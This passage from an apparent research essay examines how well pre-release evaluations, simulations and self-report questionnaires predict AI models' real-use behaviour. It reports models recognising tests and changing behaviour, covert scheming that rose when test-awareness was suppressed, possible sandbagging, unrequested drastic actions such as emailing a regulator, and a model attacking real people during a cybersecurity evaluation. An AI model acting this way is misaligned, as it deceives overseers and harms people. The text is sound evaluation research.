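Outside auditors cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

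Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the extra error may come from the smaller sample, in which a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear only about five times. The WildChat conversations were also two or three years old, from a time when people used chatbots differently.

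Outsiders also can't see the model's private reasoning, which the grader normally reads for the dishonesty categories. The reasoning shows, for example, whether the model knew that a claim was false. Without it, the average WildChat error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115).

An outside auditor could use WildChat forecasts as the low-fidelity source in a discrepancy model, but would still need observed rates from the developer to fit it. It is also unclear whether WildChat's conversations, which are with old ChatGPT models, would work as well for another company's system.

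### A correction with two parameters and three releases

The study already contains one correction of the kind that a discrepancy model makes. Scores on Challenging Prompts are much higher than real rates, because the prompts are deliberately difficult. To turn them into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line for each category,

ln(q) = α ln(x) + β

where x is the share of unsafe replies on the evaluation and q is the rate in real use. The adjustment depends only on the score, so this is an intensity correction. Each category has its own α and β, and the categories share no information. The only data for each line are one score and one observed rate for each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

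Non-violent wrongdoing, which means helping with crimes such as fraud, shows what can go wrong:

| Model | Unsafe replies on Challenging Prompts | Observed rate per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.4% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.3% | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The line's forecast for GPT-5.4 was 0.7, too low by a factor of 16. Refitting the line to these rounded figures gives a slope of about 0.8. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the researchers scored k unsafe replies out of n as (k + ½) / (n + 1). The forecast implies that this turned the zero into about 0.15%, a fiftieth of the lowest score used in the fit. With a slope of 0.8, a fiftyfold drop in the score lowers the forecast rate more than twentyfold.

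The forecast was wrong because the relationship that held between scores of 8% and 16% did not continue down to zero. Sampling noise in the score does not explain the error. A smoothed score of 0.15% corresponds to zero failures in about 320 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. Even at 0.9%, the line would forecast only about 3 per 100,000.

A Gaussian process over the score would have returned towards zero this far from its data, with wide error bars. But the straight-line mean in the model proposed for AI evaluations would have extrapolated about as badly, unless the prior allowed a slope much flatter than 1.

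The forecast for extremism was even worse, at 0.1 per 100,000 against an observed rate of 4.6 per 100,000. All three earlier models scored zero, so their smoothed scores could differ only if the number of prompts differed. Any slope fitted to those scores therefore carries no information about behaviour.

The simulation gave the better forecast in six of the nine categories. The registered test favoured it (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this as confirmation because they found and fixed a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The comparison was also uneven because only the evaluation had a correction based on past observed rates. For harassment, the corrected evaluation forecast was 47.6 and the uncorrected simulation forecast was 36.5, while the observed value was 63.4.

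### Correcting the GPT-5.4 forecasts

Could the simulation's errors for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 have improved its forecasts for GPT-5.4? Williams and colleagues did not try this. The calculation below is new. It uses only the rates they published for the nine categories of disallowed content that Challenging Prompts also covers, and starts from the log ratio for each category and release:

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
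|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Hate | 0.63 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| Sexual content | −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.71 | −0.32 | 0.44 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.32 | 1.39 | 0.00 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.10 | −0.52 | −0.05 |
| Violence | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Self-harm | −0.12 | 1.35 | −0.40 |
| Extremism | 0.43 | −0.49 | 1.26 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

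A positive number means the behaviour was more common than the simulation predicted. For harassment in GPT-5.4, the forecast was 36.5 and the observed rate was 63.4, so the number is ln(63.4 / 36.5) = 0.55.

The simplest correction assumes that the simulation is too low by the same factor everywhere. The 18 log ratios for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 average 0.319, so this correction multiplies every GPT-5.4 forecast by exp(0.319), or 1.38. This resembles a discrepancy model with only an intercept, β₀. The opposite extreme gives each category its own factor, based on the average of its two earlier log ratios. That amounts to a structure term with no correlation between categories and no shrinkage.

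Here is what the two corrections do to four of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Original forecast | One constant | Separate factor | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 50.2 | 68.3 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 34.5 | 27.6 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 21.9 | 37.4 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 7.6 | 10.2 | 3.7 |

The separate factor works well for harassment, where the simulation was too low by a similar amount each time. For hate, the two earlier errors were in opposite directions and nearly cancel, so the factor makes almost no correction when a substantial one was needed. For violent wrongdoing, the original forecast was exactly right, but the factor more than doubles it because of one large error for GPT-5.2.

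Over all nine categories, the root mean squared log ratios for GPT-5.4 are:

| Forecast | Nine categories | Without extremism and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's observed rate | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Simulation, uncorrected | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Simulation, one constant | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Simulation, separate factor for each category | 0.64 | 0.38 |

The second column omits the two rarest categories and re-estimates the constant without them, which barely changes its value. In both columns, the constant improves the forecasts and the separate factors make them worse overall. The same ordering appears one release earlier. Correcting the GPT-5.2 forecasts using only the GPT-5.1 errors changes the figure for nine categories from 0.83 to 0.75 with a constant and to 0.96 with separate factors.

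Separate factors fail because the pattern of errors over categories did not persist from model to model. If the simulation had lasting weaknesses, it would tend to understate the same categories most for each successive model. The correlation between the error patterns was −0.52 for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, −0.58 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and +0.59 for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2's pattern differed from the other two, and half of each separate factor comes from GPT-5.2.

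Another option is to correct the forecast using only the latest model's replay error. Suppose that replaying the old model on its own conversations gives half its real rate. If the environment distorts both models equally, the new model's forecast should be doubled. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, likewise compares two simulations to remove distortions they share. The study's table of directions lists a simulated rate for each old model beside the new forecast, apparently from the old model's own conversations. Correcting with these rates lowers the error for GPT-5.4 to 0.49 over nine categories and 0.27 without the two rarest, which is better than no correction but worse than the constant. Without the two rarest categories, the method would also have lowered the error for GPT-5.2 from 0.77 to 0.62, but raised it for GPT-5.1 from 0.45 to 0.50.

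### How much of the error is counting noise

Some of these log ratios come from very few cases. OpenAI gives an approximation for the noise, which in natural logarithms is

variance of the log ratio ≈ 1 / (observed cases) + 1 / (simulated cases)

The study sampled about 700,000 real conversations for GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 for each earlier model. It doesn't state how many replies went into each forecast, though Williams and colleagues give about 224,000 for one of their other simulations. With an assumed 200,000 simulated replies per forecast and one graded reply per conversation, the standard deviations from counting alone are roughly:

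| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Hate | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Self-harm | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Extremism | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The self-harm forecast for GPT-5.2, 1.3 per 100,000, would represent two or three simulated replies. One more or one fewer would have changed the log ratio considerably. The extra real conversations for GPT-5.4 help less than one might expect, because most of the noise now comes from the simulated counts. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

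However, counting noise cannot explain why the simulation understated hate for GPT-5.1 and overstated it for GPT-5.2. The log ratio for hate fell by 1.07 between the two models, and counting noise gives that difference a standard deviation of about 0.29. The large error for violent wrongdoing in GPT-5.2 is also more than four standard deviations from zero. So the simulation made real errors in particular categories, but many of them were specific to one release.

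For GPT-5.4, counting noise should produce about a third of the mean squared log ratio. Without the two rarest categories, and with the constant applied, the mean squared log ratio is 0.053, and noise alone would give about 0.039. Even a perfect category correction could therefore have removed only a little more error, at least for the seven remaining categories.

### What shrinkage would do

A discrepancy model would not choose between one constant and nine separate factors. It would start from the overall average and move each category part of the way towards its own:

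correction = overall average + w × (category average − overall average)

With two earlier releases, and ignoring uncertainty in the overall average, the weight is

w = τ² / (τ² + (ω² + v) / 2)

where τ² is the variance of category errors that last from release to release, ω² is the variance of those that are new each time, and v is the category's average noise variance. In the model proposed for AI evaluations, τ² belongs to the structure term u(s) and ω² to the nugget. A weight of 0 gives the single constant and a weight of 1 gives the separate factors.

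τ² must be estimated from the data. Only lasting errors are common to two releases, so the covariance between their log ratios over the nine categories estimates τ². For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 this covariance is −0.14. A variance cannot be negative, so the best estimate is zero, which makes every weight zero. An analyst who followed this rule before GPT-5.4 was released would have chosen the single constant, which turned out to be the better correction.

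Someone with prior reasons to expect lasting errors might still set τ² at 0.1. With ω² at 0.33, roughly in line with the two earlier releases, the weight would be 0.36 for harassment and 0.15 for extremism, which is lower because its counts are noisier. Any such weighting would have made the forecasts for GPT-5.4 somewhat less accurate. Giving every category a weight of 0.25 raises the error from 0.44 to 0.48, and a weight of 0.5 raises it to 0.53, the same as with no correction.

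A kernel could also give hate and harassment a high correlation, although their errors had the same sign for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 but opposite signs for GPT-5.2. Three releases are too few to estimate this correlation, so the modeller would have to set it by judgement.

### How little three releases can prove

The constant has the best support. The average log ratio was 0.28, 0.35 and 0.29 for the three models, so real rates were typically about a third higher than forecast for each. But the evidence that correcting for this helps is weak. For GPT-5.4, the constant improved six of nine forecasts, and chance alone would produce at least six about a quarter of the time. Most of the net gain over the nine categories came from extremism, which has the smallest counts, although a gain remains without the two rarest categories, of which extremism is one.

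The correlations between error patterns are weaker evidence still. With nine categories, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the three does. They show no sign of lasting category errors but cannot rule out modest ones. Harassment may have a lasting error, since its three log ratios agree within noise, but it stands out only in hindsight, and one of nine categories is quite likely to look steady by chance. The next release would be a fair test of whether harassment should have its own factor. The right width for that release's error bars is a separate question, which depends on whether the release resembles the earlier ones.

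The constant also applies only to the kind of behaviour it came from. Of the nine categories outside disallowed content, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too high in five and almost exactly right in a sixth. Raising all nine forecasts by a factor of 1.38 would have made those six worse. An analyst who treated all 20 categories as exchangeable would have missed this difference.

Finally, the simulator keeps changing. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 0.056% of that model's replies would break the harassment policy, and warned of "significant biases" in such estimates. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the observed rates, so the calculation above omits GPT-5.5, which would have been its fourth release. The newer simulation seems considerably better. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5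 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2, mostly consistent with counting noise.

OpenAI has continued to use simulation, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But the factor of 1.38 describes the older simulation of ordinary chat, and there is no good reason to apply it to the newer simulations. To learn the discrepancy over many releases, a developer would have to keep running the old simulation alongside the new one, or run the new one on past models whose real rates are known.

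## Experiments that change how test-like a task looks

OpenAI's forecasts and observed rates came from different conversations and different software, so each error had several possible causes. A researcher can isolate one of them by giving a model the same task twice, once as a typical test and once as a user might present it. If the second version resembles ordinary use, the difference in behaviour is the discrepancy (the Evaluation Differential with its sign reversed), and it can be measured without deployment records.

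### Benchmark questions rewritten as conversations

In *Deval*, Burden and Petrova rewrote items from 14 standard benchmarks as multi-turn conversations. They kept the possible answers the same so they could score both versions the same way. They tested 22 models from nine companies on 250 items per benchmark. A panel drawn from the same models rated the rewritten items as less recognisable as tests on 13 of the 14 benchmarks.

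Accuracy fell on most benchmarks. The largest median drop across models was 35 percentage points, on commonsense questions that models had answered almost perfectly in the original form. For a model that gets 90% of 250 items right, sampling error is about 3.7 points either way, so chance can't explain a drop of that size. The drops varied about tenfold between benchmarks.

Other properties changed differently. The spread in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, reached 57 points on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused less often on XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and more often on HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests. Its refusal rate hardly changed on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions.

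These results rule out a single intensity correction for all properties. The intensity term g depends only on the score, so it has the same value at 90% whatever the score measures. If accuracy falls from 90% to 55%, the discrepancy is −2.0 on the logit scale. The same correction would predict 55% for a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests, but Sonnet 4.6's refusals on HarmBench went up. Each property therefore needs its own g. Even a separate g for refusals might not be enough, because Sonnet 4.6's opposite shifts on XSTest and HarmBench could depend on the kind of request rather than the score.

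Burden and Petrova also found that, on ARC and MMLU, rewriting made the scores of the top eight models two to five times as spread out. The original scores had been within sampling error of one another. A discrepancy shared by all the models could produce this wider spread, as could one that differs between models. Scores near the ceiling have little room to differ, so an equal drop on the logit scale widens the gaps between them. For example, two models at 94% and 90% are four points apart. If both drop by 1 on the logit scale, they score 85% and 77%, about eight points apart. If both drop by 2, the gap is 13 points.

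Burden and Petrova attribute all the shifts to the models' response to the bare question format, which is common in training data. This explanation doesn't require a model to recognise a test. Training on many exam questions could make a model good at picking a lettered option, and a long conversation gives it more chances to make mistakes. Rewording could also disrupt a memorised answer. Format matters outside tests too. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which phrasing a prompt as a question rather than a statement changed measured sycophancy by 24 points.

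### How often models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues measured recognition of evaluations directly, using GPT-5.2 transcripts from real use, simulated deployment and traditional evaluations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript by whether it came from an evaluation. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another searched for reasoning about the oversight process, called metagaming.

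| Source of transcripts | Detector called it an evaluation | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming evaluations | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking evaluations | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

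With two more private OpenAI evaluations included, the range for traditional tests is 98.9–100%. The detector relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The first column shows what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked. It may not do so unprompted, so this is closer to an upper limit on recognition. Written mentions give a lower limit. In the reward-hacking evaluations, which tempt a model to cheat for a good score, the two limits are 100% and 1.2%, so the true figure could be almost anything. The zeros for SWE-Bench and AIME are even less informative, because the monitor checked for mentions of alignment tests and these are tests of ability.

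Some evidence that models silently recognise tests comes from their internal activity. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that translates this activity into text. It found signs of test recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a destructive-coding evaluation, but in under 1% of real conversations.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which describes pre-release testing at the AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on this work, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in a pre-release test. The same report says that GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Noticing a test should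 take much less reasoning, so a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it didn't notice one.

The 96% counts runs in which the model raised the possibility. It doesn't show how often the model behaved differently as a result, which is what a discrepancy model needs. Anthropic's figure for the same model is closer to what is needed. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

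Comparing runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't would not show whether suspicion changes its behaviour. A crude scenario may raise suspicion and also make the harmful option less tempting, so the model could behave better in the suspicious runs even if suspicion had no effect. And if the model suspects a test in 96% of runs, few are left for comparison.

### Changing what a model believes about the situation

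A better approach is to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested and leave the task alone. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, did this in their work on scheming. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test increased its covert behaviour, and inserting such reasoning reduced it. Compared with a format effect, this is much stronger evidence that awareness itself can alter a measured rate. OpenAI and Apollo also found that training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests.

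A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, needed only one extra sentence. The task was a honeypot, an environment that tempts a model to cheat, and the sentence told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour:

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with it | Change on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
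| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −1.92 |

Correcting Fable 5.2's 7% by the effect found in Fable 5.1 gives a predicted rate of 8% without the sentence, but the measured rate was 34%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The honeypot is still a test even without the sentence, so 34% is not an estimate of the rate in real use.

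The same device could help separate awareness from format. An evaluator would run the original and rewritten versions of each item with and without a sentence identifying it as a benchmark item. If the gap between versions stays the same when both carry the sentence, format is probably responsible, but if the gap mostly disappears, awareness is the better explanation. The sentence might not convince a model, though, and hardly any real user would write one like it.

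Awareness of being tested does not always improve a model's behaviour. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that models will deliberately underperform on safety tests. A model can also excuse harm by believing that a situation is simulated. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

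If this belief causes attacks, a test could overstate how often the model would attack people it recognised as real. However, Mythos 5 also attacked frequently in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The belief therefore cannot explain all of its behaviour, and discounting the attacks as a product of testing would be a mistake.

### More realistic audits

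Evaluators can also try to make their tests harder to recognise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this in Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario and imitates the user and the tools while the target model responds. The auditor drafts several versions of each step, a copy of the target criticises them, the auditor revises them, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use.

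The researchers measured realism by showing the target an audit transcript and a real one and asking which was more realistic. The win rate is how often the target chose the audit transcript, which would be half the time if it could not tell the two apart.

| Target model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
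| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

A second technique is to run the target inside the software that real coding agents use, such as Claude Code. In coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Combining the two techniques worked better than either alone.

The revisions changed the tasks as well as their appearance, so the last column of the table is not clear evidence of hidden misbehaviour in three models. The audits became longer, more gradual and less blunt, and they drifted from the assigned scenarios. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator after finding evidence of wrongdoing. The realistic audits no longer created the circumstances that triggered those steps. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, had refused openly announced harm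 but went along with it when it was part of routine work. The changes in concerning behaviour therefore combine the effect of realism with the effect of different requests, and only the effect of realism belongs in the Evaluation Differential.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using about the same amount of computing power on longer audits with many branches. The worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits did, but it was much less realistic. The longer audits suit an evaluator who wants to know whether a behaviour is possible, while the realistic audits are the better starting point for estimating how often it occurs in use.

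Rewriting a test still leaves part of the discrepancy unmeasured. On any scale, it splits into

use − test = (rewritten test − test) + (use − rewritten test)

Experiments such as Deval measure the first difference, but measuring the second requires evidence from real use. A win rate of 26% is too far from 50% for an evaluator to assume that the second difference is zero.

### A discrepancy that depends on the model's reading

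The windstorm discrepancy depends on location and simulated gust speed, and Youngman and Stephenson knew both. Recording a storm also doesn't change its strength. An AI model's behaviour, however, may depend on how it interprets the situation, which the analyst can't observe directly. That interpretation can change while the task stays the same, and it can differ between two releases given the same prompt.

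A simple mixture shows the consequence. Let a be the rate of some behaviour when the model takes the situation for a test, b the rate when it doesn't, and w the share of cases that it takes for tests. Then

rate = w × a + (1 − w) × b

In a traditional evaluation w may be close to 1, so the score is almost entirely an estimate of a. Judging by Williams and colleagues' detector, w is about 0.05 in ordinary use, so the rate there depends mostly on b. Running the evaluation more times therefore gives almost no information about b.

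A kernel based only on task similarity would place a request and its rewritten version close together, even if the model classifies one as a test and the other as real work.

### Entering test-likeness as an input

One remedy is to add test-likeness to the model as another input, much as Youngman and Stephenson added elevation in 2019. No published discrepancy model appears to do this. Let t be a score from 0 (looks like ordinary use) to 1 (looks like a test). For release j and task s,

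logit(rate) = c_j(s) + h_j(t)

where c is the release's general tendency on that task and h is a smooth function, which could have a Gaussian process prior. The part of the discrepancy that comes from presentation is then

h_j(t in use) − h_j(t in the test)

Versions of the same task with different values of t would provide the data for h. h needs the subscript j because peralice's results suggest that the effect can change greatly between releases.

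Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, supply a possible score. They ask a judge model K yes-or-no questions about whether a transcript comes from an evaluation and take the share of answers that point to one:

P(eval) = (v₁ + … + v_K) / K

where v is 1 for "evaluation" and 0 for "deployment". If four out of five answers point to an evaluation, the score is 0.8. The 12 judges that Li and colleagues tested were well above chance. A randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the judge.

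The score has faults that would carry over into h. Questions that work well with one judge can be nearly useless with another, so Li and colleagues select a separate set for each judge. The score also depends on which model wrote the transcript. When six models judged one another's real coding sessions, the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. All the judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use.

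Regenerating up to nine of the final messages with a different model did not remove this effect. This is a reason for caution about the 5.12% figure for simulated deployment, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a forecast for an unreleased model, the earlier replies come from its predecessor, and the change of style might look unnatural.

The bigger difficulty is that traditional tests have values of t near 1, while most real use is near 0. Suppose an evaluator has two versions of a test and knows that the model suspects a test in 99% of runs of the first and 80% of runs of the second. In 500 runs of each, the model breaks a rule 5% of the time in the first and 8% in the second. Extending the mixture's straight line to w = 0.05, where the model suspects a test in 5% of runs, gives an estimated rate of about 20% in real use, with a 95% interval from 6% to 34%. Even that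 interval assumes that the two versions differ only in how often the model suspects a test.

A Gaussian process for h would give a more cautious estimate for real use. With a squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 0.3, the values of h at t = 0.80 and t = 0.05 have a correlation of only 0.04, so the estimate would come almost entirely from the prior.

Replayed conversations can supply the least test-like versions of tasks that people already bring to a model. There are no real conversations to replay for a scheming scenario that exists only as a test, so evaluators would have to build convincing versions of it. The win rates for realistic audits suggest that this is still hard.

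## Questionnaire answers compared with behaviour

Realistic tests are hard to build, whereas a questionnaire takes almost no effort to run. If an AI model's answers about itself followed its behaviour closely enough, an evaluator could treat them as the output of a simulator, correct them with a few behavioural measurements and predict the behaviour that wasn't measured. Several recent studies have measured how closely self-reports and behaviour agree, usually as a correlation.

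### What a correlation is worth

Let x be a model's self-rating, y its measured behaviour, and r the correlation between them over a set of models. The best straight-line prediction of y is

ȳ + r × (s_y / s_x) × (x − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages and s_x and s_y the standard deviations. The errors of this prediction have a standard deviation of s_y√(1 − r²). Without the self-ratings, the best one can do is predict the average, ȳ, for every model, which leaves errors of s_y. The self-ratings therefore remove a fraction 1 − √(1 − r²) of the original spread.

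One can also compare a self-rating with observing the model directly. In an invented example, the rate of some behaviour averages 20% across models, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If we observe n cases from each model, the share that show the behaviour has a correlation of √(n / (n + 15)) with the model's true rate. A self-rating whose correlation with the true rate is r therefore predicts that rate as well as 15r² / (1 − r²) observed cases do.

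| Correlation | Spread removed | Worth in observed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| 0.40 | 8% | 3 |
| 0.67 | 26% | 12 |
| 0.87 | 51% | 47 |

The first three correlations come from the studies below, and the last is the correlation needed to halve the spread. Self-ratings are worth more cases when the behaviour is rare. If the rate averages 1% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the 15 becomes 98, and a correlation of 0.67 is worth about 80 cases, though a correlation of 0.09 is still worth less than one.

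### A questionnaire written for language models

Most earlier studies gave models personality questionnaires designed for people. When the answers failed to predict behaviour, the questions may have been at fault, since traits that describe people may not describe how language models differ. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, removed this ambiguity by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers.

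He gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers, each time in a new conversation. Of the 300 items, 240 were statements that the model rated on a five-point scale, and the other 60 were multiple-choice scenarios. A factor analysis, which looks for items whose scores rise and fall together, sorted 100 of the statements into five groups. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal checks. Items within a group agreed closely (Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93, where 1 is the maximum), and each model gave nearly the same answers each time.

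For behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user prompts and collected five replies to each from every model, or 2,500 replies in all. Three AI judges rated all of them. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300, which gave each model a median of 37 human ratings. The correlations over the 25 models were:

| Property | Self-rating and people | Self-rating and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
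| Responsiveness (adapts, structures, engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, confident, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-ratings and human ratings has a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.18. Even if the correlation were 0.18, self-ratings would reduce the spread by only 1.6%. Excluding verbosity, the average correlation is 0.01.

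Noise in the human ratings lowers all the correlations in the first column, but it can't explain most of these results. Contreras estimated that even a perfect self-report could have reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the property. After he corrected for unreliability in both measures, the correlations for the four properties other than verbosity still ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. Guardedness is the clearest failure, because people agreed about it more consistently than about any other property. Claude Opus 4.6's answers placed it far below the average model in guardedness, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's answers placed it a little below average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above.

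The correlation for verbosity looks stronger after the same correction, at 0.71. At that level, accounting for self-ratings would remove about 30% of the spread in true verbosity. However, the uncorrected correlation is 0.40, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras calculates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-rated verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (r = 0.12).

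The gains in the first table also assume that the analyst knows the slope of the line. In practice the analyst has to estimate it from the same few models, and the estimation error can worsen predictions more than the self-ratings improve them. With normally distributed data from 25 models, a fitted line predicts a new model better than the plain average only if the true correlation exceeds about 0.21. At a correlation of 0.09, fitting the line would make predictions about 2% worse. A prior that pulls the slope towards zero would reduce this loss, but the statistical model proposed for AI evaluations starts from a slope of 1, which suits a test score much better than a self-rating.

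Self-ratings of responsiveness appear to remove 15% of the spread when AI judges measure behaviour, but only 1.6% when humans rate it. The difference between the two correlations is significant (p = 0.04), though the test was not corrected for multiple comparisons, and it remained when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. Perhaps AI judges' ratings and self-descriptions reflect the same idea of a good assistant. Analysts need a sample of human ratings to detect this problem, even if they don't use it to correct the judges statistically, because agreement among several AI judges would not reveal it.

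Contreras also notes that the gap might come from the questionnaire format rather than from self-description itself. His rated statements and multiple-choice scenarios were meant to measure the same tendencies, but their rankings of the models were almost uncorrelated (−0.07 on average), so they cannot both be good simulators of the same behaviour.

### Advice, habits and flattery

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the questions to the behaviour more closely. They reworded 155 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as tendencies in giving advice. They built 2,262 scenarios in which a user has to choose between two actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one scenario, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and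 the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking at once, but all the human annotators preferred waiting.

The researchers tested 25 models, asking each for advice 20 times per scenario. To compare advice with self-ratings, they used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of annotators agreed, because in the others a model might just give the obviously right answer. All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on a seven-point scale of impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

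A rating below 4 and a rate above 50% conflict only if the midpoints of the two scales correspond. Even if they do, a discrepancy model can correct for the difference with an intercept, provided every AI model understates its impulsiveness by a similar amount. A more serious problem is that self-ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive, empathetic or assertive advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues also compared the statements a single model endorsed strongly with those it endorsed weakly. Stronger endorsement did not consistently go with advice that matched the statement, and for several traits the relationship was negative.

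The direction of the error also varies between studies. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compares questionnaire scores with choices in concrete scenarios. Its largest gap, 47.5 points, is for impulsiveness driven by negative emotion, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in the scenarios. The two studies use different questions and different kinds of behaviour, so both can be right, but a correction learned from one would make predictions for the other worse.

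Behaviour also depends on the role a model is playing. *Your LLM, Your Style* profiles nine models on 20 dimensions when they make their own decisions, give advice and carry out tasks. A model's profiles in different roles had an average correlation of 0.76, and the lowest was 0.37. Repeated measurements within one role agreed at 0.93, so measurement noise does not explain most of the difference. A self-report that accurately describes how a model gives advice might therefore be wrong about how it behaves as an agent.

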